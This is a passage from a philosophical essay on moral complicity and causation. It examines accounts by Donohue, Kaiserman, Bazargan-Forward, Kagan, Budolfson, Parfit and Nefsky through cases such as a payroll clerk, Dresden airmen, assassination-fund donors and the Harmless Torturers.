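Whether the clerk is complicit depends on which plan we consider. If the plan is to run a plating business cheaply, both she and the cook take part in it. Suppose instead that the plan is only to get the drums into the river without attracting attention, and that the managers have disguised the drivers' supplement as ordinary overtime. Then the clerk carries out one step of the plan every month, whether or not she knows it, and the cook carries out none. The narrower plan gives the more believable result, but a firm's larger plans contain smaller ones, and the definition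 does not specify which to use.

The idea of blameless complicity is useful here, though it may sound contradictory. If the clerk discovers what the supplement was for, we would expect her to be more troubled than a stranger who read about the dumping in a newspaper. She might reasonably want to know what she had been paying for and for how long.

A more serious problem is that people can carry out plans that wrong them. Salomone-Sehr gives the example of a woman who does most of the housework under an arrangement, perhaps not of her own making, that lets her husband have a career. She takes part in an oppressive plan and may feel complicit in it, though Salomone-Sehr leaves open whether she is right to feel this way. But if taking part in a wrongful plan is enough for complicity, she is complicit in her own oppression, and that conclusion is still somewhat troubling even if she is blameless.

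### Saying nothing

Benedict sits on the board of a corporation that he knows is doing something seriously wrong. He says nothing to the other directors, to regulators or to the press. He need not intend to promote the wrong, and perhaps the corporation would have carried on whatever he said. Donohue (2024), in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, argues that he is complicit because he has failed in a duty concerning other people's deliberation. On her deliberative view, a person is complicit in someone else's wrongful act if they fail in such a duty with respect to that act and the other person goes on to do it.

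Donohue does not list all of these duties, but she thinks one is to take reasonable care that our conduct does not give other people false beliefs or confirm false beliefs they already hold. She also draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that we have a duty to object when people say things that are false, unwarranted or harmful. Like the duty of charity, this duty does not require us to act on every occasion. Whether someone has to object in a particular case depends partly on what others are doing and on their own social status, since objecting is riskier for some people than for others.

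Donohue applies a theory about speech and silence to the driver of a getaway car by arguing that actions express moral views too. If a driver takes a friend to the airport to meet his daughter, the fact that this helps him counts in favour of driving. The fact that it helps him to rob a bank would count in favour only if robbing the bank were permissible. So a driver who knows about the robbery acts as though it were permissible, whatever she privately believes, and this breaches her duty to take care over what others believe. Donohue does not rely on the driver's complicity to show what her driving expresses, because the argument would then be circular.

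In Donohue's earlier dissertation, *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (2021), a student, Brianna, nods along while her roommate explains her plan to cheat in an exam. The roommate would have cheated anyway. Donohue holds that Brianna is partly responsible for the cheating and is open to criticism for it. If a wrong has victims, someone complicit in this way may owe them an apology or reparation.

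One might object that Brianna has no duty to tell her roommate something the roommate already knows and will ignore. Donohue answers that we should be less confident about what other people will do, and that some duties, such as keeping certain promises, hold even when fulfilling them brings no visible benefit. She admits that this is not much of an argument. In the dissertation, she raises the harder objection that Brianna may be responsible for keeping quiet without being responsible for the cheating. A lifeguard who fails to warn a swimmer about a current has breached a duty whose point is to prevent drowning, so it is natural to connect him to the death. It is less clear that the point of talking honestly with one's roommate is to prevent her from cheating.

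The dissertation claims only that a deliberative failure is sufficient for complicity. By 2024, Donohue also thinks that it is necessary, which is difficult to reconcile with cases of secret help. The woman who delayed the patrol car misled the police about needing assistance, but she gave nobody the impression that robbing banks was permissible, because nobody knew she was helping. Yet she seems as much an accomplice as the getaway driver. Donohue suggests that we might want to separate cooperation from complicity, so she could say that the woman cooperated in the robbery without being complicit in it. That would save the theory, but it would leave out much of what people ordinarily mean by "complicity".

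If the clerk does not know about the dumping, and could not easily have found out, Donohue's account excludes her. If she does know, her silence is less clearly a failure than Benedict's, because his role as a director requires him to object to what the company is doing, while she is junior and might lose her job. But she also acts by entering the supplement. Whether the dumping is permissible bears on whether to pay people for doing it, so by entering the payment she acts as though it is permissible. Paying the cook does not express this. The clerk might protest to her manager every month and still enter the supplement, like a getaway driver who objects to the robbery while driving the robber to the bank. Donohue thinks this driver is still complicit but acknowledges that others disagree.

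### One phenomenon or several?

These philosophers may not all be describing the same thing. In *Making Sense of Complicity*, Oidermaa (2026) surveys a literature she finds deeply fragmented. She distinguishes three kinds of disagreement, about which cases count as complicity, what follows from being complicit, and what makes someone complicit. She considers the first kind relatively tractable, unlike the other two.

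Some of the disagreement about the payroll clerk seems to come from different views of what follows from being complicit. Bazargan-Forward asks whether she is liable to sanctions. Pauer-Studer wants to show why people may owe others an explanation and a justification for belonging to an institution. The clerk could owe an explanation to the people who live downstream without being liable for the cost of cleaning the river. So one philosopher can include her among the complicit and another exclude her without contradicting each other.

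We can separately ask what makes her complicit by considering how she could stop. Speaking up might satisfy Donohue's duty, but she would still be carrying out the plan whenever she entered the supplement. Resigning would end both her role and her part in the plan, but she could resign without telling anyone about the river. The owner could withdraw his instructions to the managers while keeping his post. If someone can end one of these ties without ending the others, the ties are probably distinct. In her dissertation, Donohue allowed that the best account of complicity might have to list several grounds.

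In her dissertation, Oidermaa proposes a single ground for complicity. She argues that people are complicit when their substandard quality of will, roughly a lack of proper moral concern, helps to explain the wrongness of what someone else does. This would unify the subject but exclude Salomone-Sehr's blameless accomplices. A clerk whose managers had deceived her about the supplement, for example, would show no lack of concern, so she would not count as complicit. In another paper, Oidermaa argues that writers who hold all of us complicit in structural injustices are discussing different phenomena from those covered by the standard accounts of complicity.

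One reason to leave causation out is that it seems unable to explain complicity in overdetermined harms. Oidermaa reports that most writers on complicity believe this, though several (including Jensen, and Lepora and Goodin) argue that causal accounts can handle such harms. Donohue reads Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) as treating a causal contribution as necessary for complicity. If causal accounts succeed, we do not need the idea of agency to explain why someone who gives superfluous money to a murderer is complicit. Benedict's silence would still need explaining, unless failing to speak can be a cause.

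## Can an act be a cause when the outcome would have happened anyway?

Kutz and others infer that the airman did not cause the fire at Dresden, because the city would have burned without him. Their inference relies on the legal but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it.

This counterfactual ("but-for") test usually gives the right answer, but it fails in some simple cases. Kaiserman's *Against Accomplice Liability* (2021) describes three people who vote unanimously to elect a new chair of a philosophy faculty. Two votes would have been enough, so the candidate would still have won without any one of the three. Under the test, then, nobody's vote caused her election.

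If the votes caused the result only together, each voter can say that he was not a cause, and we still have to explain what connects him to the group that caused it. Before looking for a connection that isn't causal, we should ask whether the but-for test is correct.

### Necessary to a sufficient set

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test, known as NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, an act is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, and the other conditions in the set would not have guaranteed it on their own. The act is a cause even if some other set of conditions would have guaranteed the outcome without it.

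Suppose the three voters are Ann, Ben and Carl. Ann's and Ben's votes together guarantee the election, and Ben's vote alone doesn't, so Ann's vote is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two. But the three votes together would still guarantee the election if any one of them were removed, so none is a cause under the but-for test.

Kaiserman's own account is similar. Several events are each a cause of an outcome if they are jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances and no smaller group of them is. Whether an event counts as a cause therefore depends heavily on what we include in "the circumstances", as Kaiserman's treatment of Judge Tally shows. Kutz thinks Tally's telegram was redundant and therefore not a cause of Ross's death. Kaiserman replies that the telegram was not redundant if it closed off a chance of escape. In that case, the killers' determination alone left open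 whether Ross would get away, but together with Tally's interference it made his death inevitable.

This works only if we don't treat Ross's likely response to the warning as part of the circumstances. If he would have ignored it, and we hold that fixed, the killers' efforts were sufficient without Tally's help. Kaiserman thinks the context determines what to hold fixed, so the test requires more judgment than it seems to.

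### A hundred and forty donors

In Bazargan-Forward's case Assassination Fund, a villain asks other criminals for money to have a political figure killed. Hundreds of small gifts bring in far more than she needs, and she hires a hitman. Bazargan-Forward gives no figures, so let's suppose that the hitman charges $10,000 and that 140 people give $100 each, for a total of $14,000. If any one donor had given nothing, the fund would still have held $13,900, which is enough to pay the hitman, so no single donor makes a difference. The villain would have fallen short only if at least 41 donors had kept their money.

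Bazargan-Forward claims that no gift was "a necessary element of a set of funds sufficient for hiring the assassin". This is mistaken, because each gift was necessary to the sufficiency of some smaller set, though not to that of the whole fund. The seventh donor's gift and any 99 others total exactly $10,000. Without hers they total $9,900, which is too little to hire the assassin. The same is true of every other donor's gift. Bazargan-Forward describes a version of this test himself when he introduces theories of causation, and his version doesn't require us to use the largest set available. The case therefore doesn't show that the donors contributed nothing.

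He also imagines a gift "lying at the bottom of the barrel, unused", which is harder for a causal theory to handle. Suppose the villain stacks the money in order of arrival and pays the hitman with the first 100 gifts. The 120th donor's $100 is still in the barrel when the victim dies. The NESS test, as stated, counts her as a cause because her gift and the first 99 would also have made $10,000. But it would also count a second hitman who arrived armed and determined to kill, but found the victim already dead. Philosophers call such cases preemption, because one process brings about the outcome before another can.

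The test must therefore also require that the steps leading from the set to the outcome really took place. The villain never paid anyone with the 120th gift, for example. Under this requirement, only the first 100 of the 140 donors helped to pay for the killing.

The other 40 may have contributed in a different way. If the villain waited until the appeal had closed, the size of the fund might have encouraged her to go ahead. If she hired the hitman as soon as the 100th gift arrived, the later gifts came too late to encourage her. If everyone paid into one bank account and she withdrew $10,000 from it, there is probably no fact about whose money she spent. We would then have no reason to treat the donors differently, and it seems right to say that all 140 contributed.

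So whether the 120th donor helped to cause the death depends on how the villain kept her money, which has no bearing on how badly the donor behaved. Bazargan-Forward thinks she is liable for the murder either way, because she accepted the villain's promise to use the money for it. If her donation was not a cause, a causal theorist has to say that she tried to help pay for a murder and failed. This is less strange than it sounds, since we already distinguish a murderer from someone who shoots and misses, but it is still uncomfortable to put the 100th and 101st donors on different sides of that line.

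Blomberg (2024), in *Authority-Based Accountability is Causally Extended Accountability*, doubts that a promise can replace a causal connection. His target is a later version of Bazargan-Forward's theory, on which someone who gives instructions can be accountable for the wrongful purpose of another person's act. In one case, an athlete hires a thug to maim a rival. In a variation, the thug forgets the job and later maims the rival for insulting him in the street, without realising who she is. Bazargan-Forward's theory implies that the maiming still has the purpose of helping the athlete to win. Blomberg compares this to someone who decides to go to the gym in order to sleep better, forgets, and goes a week later because a poster makes him want a six-pack. He does what he decided to do, but he isn't exercising in order to sleep better.

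This is a good objection, and it also makes the verdict about the damaged orchids harder to accept, because the woman's request played no part in the cleaning. Similarly, if the villain had already hired the hitman when the 120th gift arrived, it is hard to see how accepting her promise could make the 120th donor answerable for the murder.

### When and how the city burned

Defenders of the but-for test can refine it instead of giving it up. The philosopher David Lewis, who developed the best-known modern theory of this kind, later suggested also asking whether the event would have occurred at the same time and in the same way. Dresden would have burned without any one aircraft, but perhaps one street would have caught fire a little later. In that case, an airman affected when and how the city burned, though not whether it burned.

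The refined test may count too many things as causes. A cook who gave the pilot a heavy breakfast also changed, very slightly, how the raid went. A defender could reply that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for being a cause, but would then need another condition to exclude the cook. The refined test also handles the donors less well than NESS does. If the seventh donor had kept her money, the villain would have used the 101st gift instead, and the hitman could have fired the same shot at the same moment. The death doesn't depend on the seventh gift even in its details, yet that gift helped to pay for it.

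Either test is enough to block Kutz's inference, which requires the simple but-for test. If we reject the but-for test, the fact that the outcome would have happened anyway no longer shows that an airman wasn't a cause. If we refine it as Lewis did, the airman probably counts as a cause. He can truthfully tell a survivor that he made no difference, but it doesn't follow that he did not cause her suffering.

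Cases where people don't act together are also a problem for Kutz. Suppose two strangers shoot a man at the same instant, neither knowing about the other, and either wound would have killed him. They share no goal, so the Complicity Principle doesn't apply. Kutz's account of individual action requires causation, so if overdetermination rules out causation, nobody is accountable for the death. The same might be true of fishing crews who each pursue their own catch and together destroy a fishery that would have collapsed even if any one boat had stayed in port. Kutz could use something like the NESS test for these cases, but then overdetermination would no longer give him a reason to abandon causation in the case of the airmen.

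None of this refutes Kutz's theory. He can still argue that participation matters even where causation is absent, as with the jammed bomb doors. But he can't establish this from the fact that a thousand aircraft were more than the raid needed.

### The worker and the substitute

Under the NESS test, if George takes the job at the weapons laboratory, he is one of the causes of any weapon it produces. His experiments, the laboratory's funding and his colleagues' results are together sufficient for the weapon. The funding and his colleagues' results are not sufficient without his experiments, because nobody else did that work.

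The rival's willingness to take George's job was also an actual fact. Together with the laboratory's money and its determination to fill the post, it more or less guaranteed that somebody would do the research, so the unamended NESS test would count it as a cause of a weapon he never worked on. We can exclude it for the same reason as the unspent gifts: the steps from his willingness to a weapon never took place. (George may have accepted partly because he heard about the rival, but then the rival would have influenced George's decision without doing any of the research.) The worker who does the job therefore contributes causally, unlike a substitute who was never hired, even if the substitute wanted the job more.

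Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says, "If I don't do it, somebody else will." Gardner allows that if someone shot this dealer today, the year's figures for arms dealing would hardly change. But the dealer has added his own sales and subtracted sales his competitors would have made. Gardner denies that these cancel out, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for theirs. He can mention the sales he displaced only to justify his own, and only if he made his own to prevent theirs, which he clearly didn't.

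The same reasoning applies to help that wasn't needed. Suppose someone lends a burglar tools, and the burglar uses them but could have got in without them. The tools still helped, so the lender contributed to the burglary that took place. Gardner calls this making a difference, but "causal contribution" is a better description because the number of burglaries is the same either way.

Gardner's condition about motives is more doubtful. It implies that George can justify taking the job if he takes it to slow the research down, but not if he takes it for the salary and happens to work slowly. Someone who cares mainly about the weapon's victims may not see why George's reasons should matter so much. This disagreement is about whether George can justify his contribution, not whether he made one.

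Kaiserman thinks that being replaceable can reduce the size of an event's contribution to an outcome. He measures the contribution by how close the event came to being sufficient for the outcome by itself. To calculate this, he divides the probability of the outcome given that event by the sum of the corresponding probabilities for all the events that together caused the outcome.

In his example, a murderer has two helpers, one who sells him a gun and one who helps him find his victim. Suppose guns are easy to get, so the information alone gives him a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. The victim is hard to find, so the gun alone gives him only a 10 per cent chance. The informant therefore contributes nine times as much as the gun dealer. If guns were scarce and the victim easy to find, the gun dealer would contribute more. A replaceable helper still contributes something, but less than one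 the murderer could not have replaced.

### Causing someone else's free choice

Besides overdetermination, another reason people have had for keeping causation out of complicity is that an accomplice acts through someone who could have refused. The hitman, for example, could have kept the $10,000 without carrying out the killing.

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held in *Causation in the Law* that a free, deliberate and informed human act breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and a harm. Kaiserman gives the example of someone who plants a bomb outside a house and lights the fuse. The wind puts the fuse out, and a passing arsonist relights it. The person who planted the bomb is not guilty of murder, although nobody would have died without him. Following Hart and Honoré, the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish argued that accomplices influence principals but do not cause their acts,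 because a person who acts freely might always have acted otherwise. If so, an accomplice's liability cannot rest on causing the harm, and the law needs complicity as a separate basis for it.

In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore thinks that people who help or encourage someone to cause a death usually cause it themselves, and that to kill is to cause a death. It follows that someone who intentionally helps a murderer, and thereby causes the death, has intentionally killed, and we can convict him as a principal. We would then rarely need a separate doctrine of complicity. But Moore accepts that some accomplices are not causes, such as people whose shouts of encouragement the principal never hears.

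Gardner (2008), in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, agrees with Moore that one person can cause another's free act, but he thinks killing is more than causing a death. In his view, to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to someone else's killing. A client who pays a hitman causes the death through him, but only the hitman kills. Gardner also rejects Moore's assumption that if one thing causes a second and the second causes a third, the first must cause the third. He thinks it follows only that the first contributes to the third. He holds that there are many kinds of causal contribution, and that accomplices contribute to harm by contributing to what principals do. He can therefore say that the client and the hitman commit different wrongs, even though both are causally connected to the death.

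Kaiserman thinks it is ad hoc to introduce different kinds of causal contribution without independent reasons for them. On his view, a dealer who knowingly sells a gun to a murderer contributes to causing a death but does not cause it by himself, because the buyer might still change his mind. If the dealer had instead threatened to kill the buyer unless he fired, the buyer would have had no reasonable alternative, and the threat would have been sufficient by itself to cause the death. Kaiserman can therefore explain why free choices seemed special to Hart and Honoré without accepting that such choices cut off every earlier contribution.

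He would abolish accomplice liability and create new offences of contributing to the causing of a harm, with sentences that reflect the size of the contribution. Under present law, courts can convict someone of a serious crime for giving very little help. In a 1925 Alabama case he cites, bringing a bootlegger lunch so that he could keep working was enough to make someone guilty of manufacturing the liquor.

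Kaiserman generally regards people who help or encourage a killer as only partly responsible for the death. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, disagrees, at least about people who intend the death. In one example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, expecting an 80 per cent chance that this will lead to Mouzone's death. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does. In a second version, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same 80 per cent chance of success. Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully blameworthy for the killing in both versions, and that Omar is too in the first, because blaming one of them doesn't reduce the blame the other deserves.

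Kaiserman would presumably treat the two versions differently because Omar, unlike a gun, could choose, and he had a reasonable alternative. But Stringer relied on Omar just as he relied on the gun, and the odds were the same. Omar's freedom explains why Omar is to blame, but it is less clear why it should reduce Stringer's blame. Blomberg seems right about this case. It doesn't follow that one of 140 donors is fully blameworthy for a murder, because Omar acted on Stringer's news, whereas the villain could have done without any particular gift.

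### The limits of causation

If a cause is any necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome, every outcome has a great many causes. The hitman's mother is a cause of the killing, and so is whoever sold him his shoes, if he needed them to get there. At the metal-plating firm, the payroll clerk contributes to the dumping by entering the drivers' supplement, but the cook may also contribute if the drivers rely on canteen food to work through the night. To explain why the clerk should be more troubled than the cook, we also have to ask what each of them knew and intended, and how much their help mattered. Causation could still be necessary for complicity, but it can't be sufficient.

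A causal condition also excludes some people whom many would count as complicit. The airman with the jammed bomb doors may have contributed by drawing fire away from the other aircraft or by keeping up their crews' morale. If he did neither, a causal theorist has to treat him like the 120th donor. Gardner accepts this kind of result and says that unheard encouragement is at most a failed attempt at complicity. When we are already convinced that a person is complicit, we are tempted to keep looking for some small effect, but any effect we find may not be what convinced us.

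Defenders of a causal condition think these exclusions are worth accepting. They argue that when we blame someone for a harm, we want her to see that her choices help explain why it happened. If her choices don't help explain it, we can still blame her for what she tried to do.

Silence is harder to count as a cause. Moore doesn't count omissions as causes, whereas Gardner thinks any adequate theory of causation must. Suppose Gardner is right, and that Benedict is one of nine directors, all silent, in a corporation that would stop its wrongdoing if five of them objected. Any five silences are enough to ensure that too few directors object, and Benedict's silence is necessary to some set of five. He therefore contributes to the wrong, even though the corporation would have continued if he alone had objected. But if the chief executive would have ignored a unanimous board, the directors' silence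 is not a cause. Donohue could still call Benedict complicit. A causal theorist could criticise Benedict for failing to object, but would have to deny that this made him complicit in what the corporation did.

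## Can small chances or sets of acts explain the wrong?

Suppose the airman's bombs were among the causes of the fire. He may still ask what was wrong with dropping them if everyone in the city would have fared the same without him. This question is hardest for consequentialists, who judge an act by comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise. Several philosophers have tried to answer it by appealing only to effects, either those the act might have had or those of the set of acts it belongs to. If one of these answers works, we may not need complicity as a separate idea.

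### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) opens with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. He admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't.

The paper is best known for a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village and each eat one tribesman's lunch. In Futility Closet's retelling, *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits have qualms about repeating the raid a week later, until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans. Nobody can tell the difference between 100 beans and 99, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The tribesmen go hungry again, and each bandit says he has harmed no one.

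Glover answers with what he calls the principle of divisibility. *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of Pomona College course notes on the paper, describes the principle as counting each act as a fraction of the harm rather than as zero. In each week, the bandits ate 10,000 beans between them, so each bandit took 100 beans, or one lunch.

The principle applies where each act has a real effect that is too small to notice. Glover contrasts this with an absolute threshold, as in an election, where votes beyond the winning one add nothing. He thinks an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but he warns that people often overlook side effects. For instance, a vote for a losing party may slow its decline, because parties that lose support tend to go on losing it. The principle therefore applies to the airman, as it does to the bandits, if every bomb load at Dresden left a few people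 slightly worse off, but not if the firestorm needed 700 aircraft and grew no worse with 1,000.

Derek Parfit showed that dividing the harm equally goes wrong when some of the acts were unnecessary. Suppose four people are enough to save 25 lives, and I could either join them or save someone else on my own. If I join, my equal share is five lives, so joining seems better than saving one. But the other four would have saved the 25 without me, and the person I could have saved dies.

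### A one in twenty-five chance

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Buying one chicken, for example, has no visible effect on how many the butcher orders. But if he orders another 25 whenever he has sold 25, a shopper who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens. Since 1/25 × 25 = 1, buying one chicken causes, in expectation, one more to be raised and killed. The result is the same for any order size T, because the chance is 1/T and the effect is T chickens. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than the shopper enjoys eating it, so he concludes that she shouldn't buy it.

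Whether a shopper makes a difference depends on how many people buy chickens in total, not on whether she is the 25th customer in the queue. If exactly 50 people buy chickens today, all 50 make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer had any of them stayed away. If 67 people buy chickens, nobody makes a difference, including the 50th customer, because the butcher would have ordered the same two crates for 66.

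The same reasoning can apply to the airman if, like Lepora and Goodin, we assess his flight before take-off. But they ask whether a contribution was necessary in some possible course of events, not how much harm to expect from it.

Kagan accepts that the argument depends on ignorance. If a shopper knew that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens, a consequentialist would have no objection to her purchase, apart from its influence on others. The same would hold for an airman who was certain that his load was surplus. Even when an airman's flight is wrong on this argument, it is wrong because of the few deaths it could be expected to add, whereas Kutz holds him accountable for the whole raid.

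### Richard's T-shirts

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that the real chance of triggering an order is often much smaller than this. In his counterexample, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them, and a neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning seems to give each customer a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, an expected effect of one extra shirt. But a purchase makes a difference only if exactly 18,000 other shirts sell that month, and sales never come close to that, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero.

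Budolfson thinks the meat trade has similar slack. Some meat always goes out of date and ends up as dog food, and each stage between the shop and the farm has buffers like this. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by what their land and money will support, so a one-cent change in price would hardly affect them. He says the buffers don't have to be large, as long as they are reliable.

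The butcher and Richard differ in how their likely sales compare with their thresholds. If a shop sells anywhere from 40 to 160 chickens a day, five multiples of 25 fall within that range, and the chance that a purchase reaches a threshold is about 1 in 25. Richard's usual range contains no threshold. Philosophers disagree about which example real markets resemble, which is an empirical question. Alastair Norcross maintains that complicated supply chains don't defeat the calculations that he and Kagan rely on. According to Asker's *The problem of collective impact* (2023), Brian Hedden replies to Budolfson that people seldom know how close they are to a threshold. That is true, but Richard's customers only need to know that they are reliably far from the threshold, not exactly how far.

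One of Budolfson's asides is more troubling for anyone who hopes to explain the wrong by the expected difference each act makes, rather than by complicity. He imagines farmers who deliberately breed surplus animals so that no single purchase can affect how many they raise. The farmers would behave even worse than before, yet their customers would now be blameless by this standard. Similarly, a commander could clear his bomber crews of blame by sending twice as many aircraft as he needed. It is hard to believe that organisers can excuse their helpers by recruiting more than they need.

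Budolfson says that someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same otherwise. He is less sure that shoppers are complicit by supporting the farms, because a purchase that doesn't affect production probably doesn't affect the farms' revenue either. Dropping bombs on people looks much more like joining an assault than like buying a chicken, but that comparison explains the wrong by the victims' rights, not by small chances.

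### The Harmless Torturers

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each have one victim, wired to a machine. Each torturer turns up the current in a thousand steps, none of which the victim can feel on its own, and the victim ends up in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that raises the current by one step on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

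Glover's principle would count each torturer as inflicting a thousandth of the harm on each victim. But the principle is harder to apply to pain than to missing beans, because a bean can be missing without anyone noticing, while it is doubtful that a pain can get worse without feeling worse. Parfit therefore offered another explanation, quoted in the New Statesman: "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

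Kagan thinks we don't need sets here, because the case as Parfit describes it is impossible. Suppose we ask a victim at each step whether he is in pain. With no current, he says no. If each step felt exactly like the one before, he would say no at every step. But at the thousandth step he is in agony and says yes, so at least one step must feel different from the one before. Any torturer might be the one who causes such a change, so this is another case in which each person has a small chance of causing a noticeable harm.

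The argument assumes that the victim's answers reliably reflect what he feels. But near the borderline he might say yes at one moment and no at the next without any change in the sensation. According to Asker, the philosopher Julia Nefsky thinks that arguments of this kind fail. If Kagan is right, though, the case of the torturers raises the same questions about probability as that of the butcher's customers. Shrader-Frechette (1987) had already argued that probabilistic risk assessment handles supposedly imperceptible effects on large numbers of people better than Parfit's framework does.

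### Which acts belong to the set?

Parfit also used sets of acts to explain overdetermined harms. When two gunmen fire fatal shots at a man at the same moment, neither gunman alone makes him worse off. But he would have lived if neither had fired, so Parfit says that together they harm him.

This needs some restriction, because the man would also have lived if neither gunman had fired and the postman had stayed in bed. Petersson (2004) explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that Parfit picks out the smallest set of acts without which the person would not have been harmed. The postman's round is not needed, so the set excludes it.

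"Smallest" is harder to apply to a large raid. Suppose again that the firestorm needed 700 of the 1,000 aircraft. Dresden would have escaped it if any 301 had stayed on the ground, so there are many such sets of 301 flights, and every flight belongs to some of them. But Dresden would also have escaped if the commander had not given the order, and his order is a set of one. If the smallest set is the one with the fewest acts, he alone burned the city. To include the crews, we would have to accept any set that has no unnecessary members, even if a smaller set exists.

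Petersson thinks an act belongs to the relevant set because of its causal relation to the harm. The gunman's shot is wrong because of its role in killing the man, although he would have died without it. An act can therefore be wrong because of its effects even when it leaves nobody worse off. On this interpretation, Parfit's principle is closer to the NESS test than to Kutz's theory, because merely taking part doesn't put an act in the set.

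### Wrong together, right separately

Frank Jackson thought consequentialists were right to assess each person's act by its own effects. He located the wrong in what the group did, since a group can have an alternative that none of its members has alone. The gunmen could have spared the man together, but neither could have done so alone.

Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft that draws on Jackson, gives up the appeal to sets and calls it his own mistake. He discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which you and I each choose between A and B and cannot communicate. The outcome is best if we both choose B, second-best if we both choose A, and bad if we choose differently. If we both choose A, each of us has done the best he could given the other's choice, although together we could have done better. Parfit thinks it is coherent to say that each of us acted rightly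 but that we together acted wrongly, just as each of us may be weak although we are strong together.

He pictures better outcomes as higher ground, and the people who overdetermine a harm as standing in a flat valley, where nobody can get higher by moving alone. But he also says that only individuals can deserve blame, so if each of us is blameless, nobody is to blame. If we told a survivor that the raid was wrong but that no airman acted wrongly, we would be accepting the result that led Kutz to reject the Individual Difference Principle.

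Parfit can avoid this in many cases because he ties blame to what people have reason to believe, not to what actually happens. A gunman who fires when the other gunman might miss is to blame for risking a death. But this explanation again relies on the difference he could expect to make, so it doesn't help if he was certain that the other would hit.

Regan wanted a moral theory that would guarantee the best possible results from the people who followed it, however many there were. Under his cooperative utilitarianism, roughly, each person should join with whoever else is willing to cooperate and do his part in the group's best plan, given what people outside the group will do. Two cooperative gunmen would both hold their fire. But if one is determined to shoot, the other has nobody to cooperate with, and the victim dies whether or not this second gunman fires.

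Katz (2016), in *Do We Need a Doctrine of Complicity?*, uses cooperative utilitarianism to test Moore's claim that criminal law could do without complicity if we understood causation properly. He concludes that in some cases of coordination, only a doctrine of complicity gives the result we want. Consequentialists, at least, seem to need a further explanation when a gunman joins in beside someone determined to shoot. The gunman's shot may be a cause of the death, but on their view that doesn't explain why he should have held his fire.

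### Helping without making a difference

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) argues that an act can help to bring something about even if it could not make a difference. She points out that people vote for a candidate because they think their votes will help her win, even though they don't expect a single ballot to decide the election.

Asker adapts one of Parfit's cases to explain this. Ten thousand people are suffering from thirst in a desert, and 10,000 others each have a pint of water to put in a cart. The water will be shared equally among the thirsty. One pint gives each of them one ten-thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. On Nefsky's account, my pint can still help as long as, when I give it, it is possible that the thirst will go unrelieved partly because too few people gave, and also possible that it will be relieved partly because enough people did. If either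 is impossible, my pint is superfluous.

We can apply this to harms. An airman's bombs could help to burn the city if, when he dropped them, the fire could still either fail for lack of bombs or take hold because there were enough. We don't need to know whether his load was decisive, or even had any chance of being decisive. If he arrived when nothing could stop the city from burning, his bombs could no longer help to burn it, though they might still help to kill people in other ways.

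In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo objects that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in some cases. He adds that even if we sometimes have a reason to act when we seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the one Nefsky identifies. In the desert case, for example, if my pint makes nobody any less thirsty, it is unclear why the progress it makes should matter.

Asker raises a related problem about how strong the reason is. Nefsky suggests that its strength depends partly on the size of the causal contribution and on how open the outcome is. A tiny contribution to an almost settled outcome therefore gives us a very weak reason, and expected differences tend to be negligible in the same cases. Nefsky can reply that helping matters in itself, but then she has to explain why it matters so much when it is so unlikely to achieve anything.

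Nefsky also argues that duties in these cases are imperfect, meaning that we must do our part often enough but not on every occasion. So a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong, even if someone who drives all the time is failing in a duty. This seems sensible for driving but strange for the airman, who can hardly defend helping to burn one city by pointing out that he didn't help burn others.

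### If someone else would do it

The earlier cases were difficult because they involved too many contributors, but George's case raises the problem of replaceability. A keener rival will take the job at the weapons laboratory if he doesn't. If George's taking the job really makes no difference, Glover's view implies that it isn't wrong.

Calculating the expected difference an act makes takes into account the chance that no replacement turns up. Suppose George would do one year's work on a weapon. If he refuses, there is a 90 per cent chance that an equally productive rival will do it and a 10 per cent chance that nobody will. Taking the job then adds a tenth of a year's work in expectation. But if the rival would do a fifth more work than George, refusing leads to an average of 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 years' work, so George slows the research in expectation by accepting. The method therefore accounts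 for replaceability, but it may imply that he should take the job.

Jackson could say that George and his rival together had the option of leaving the post empty. That lets us criticise what the two would do together, but not what George does alone if the rival is determined to accept. Cooperative utilitarianism has the same difficulty.

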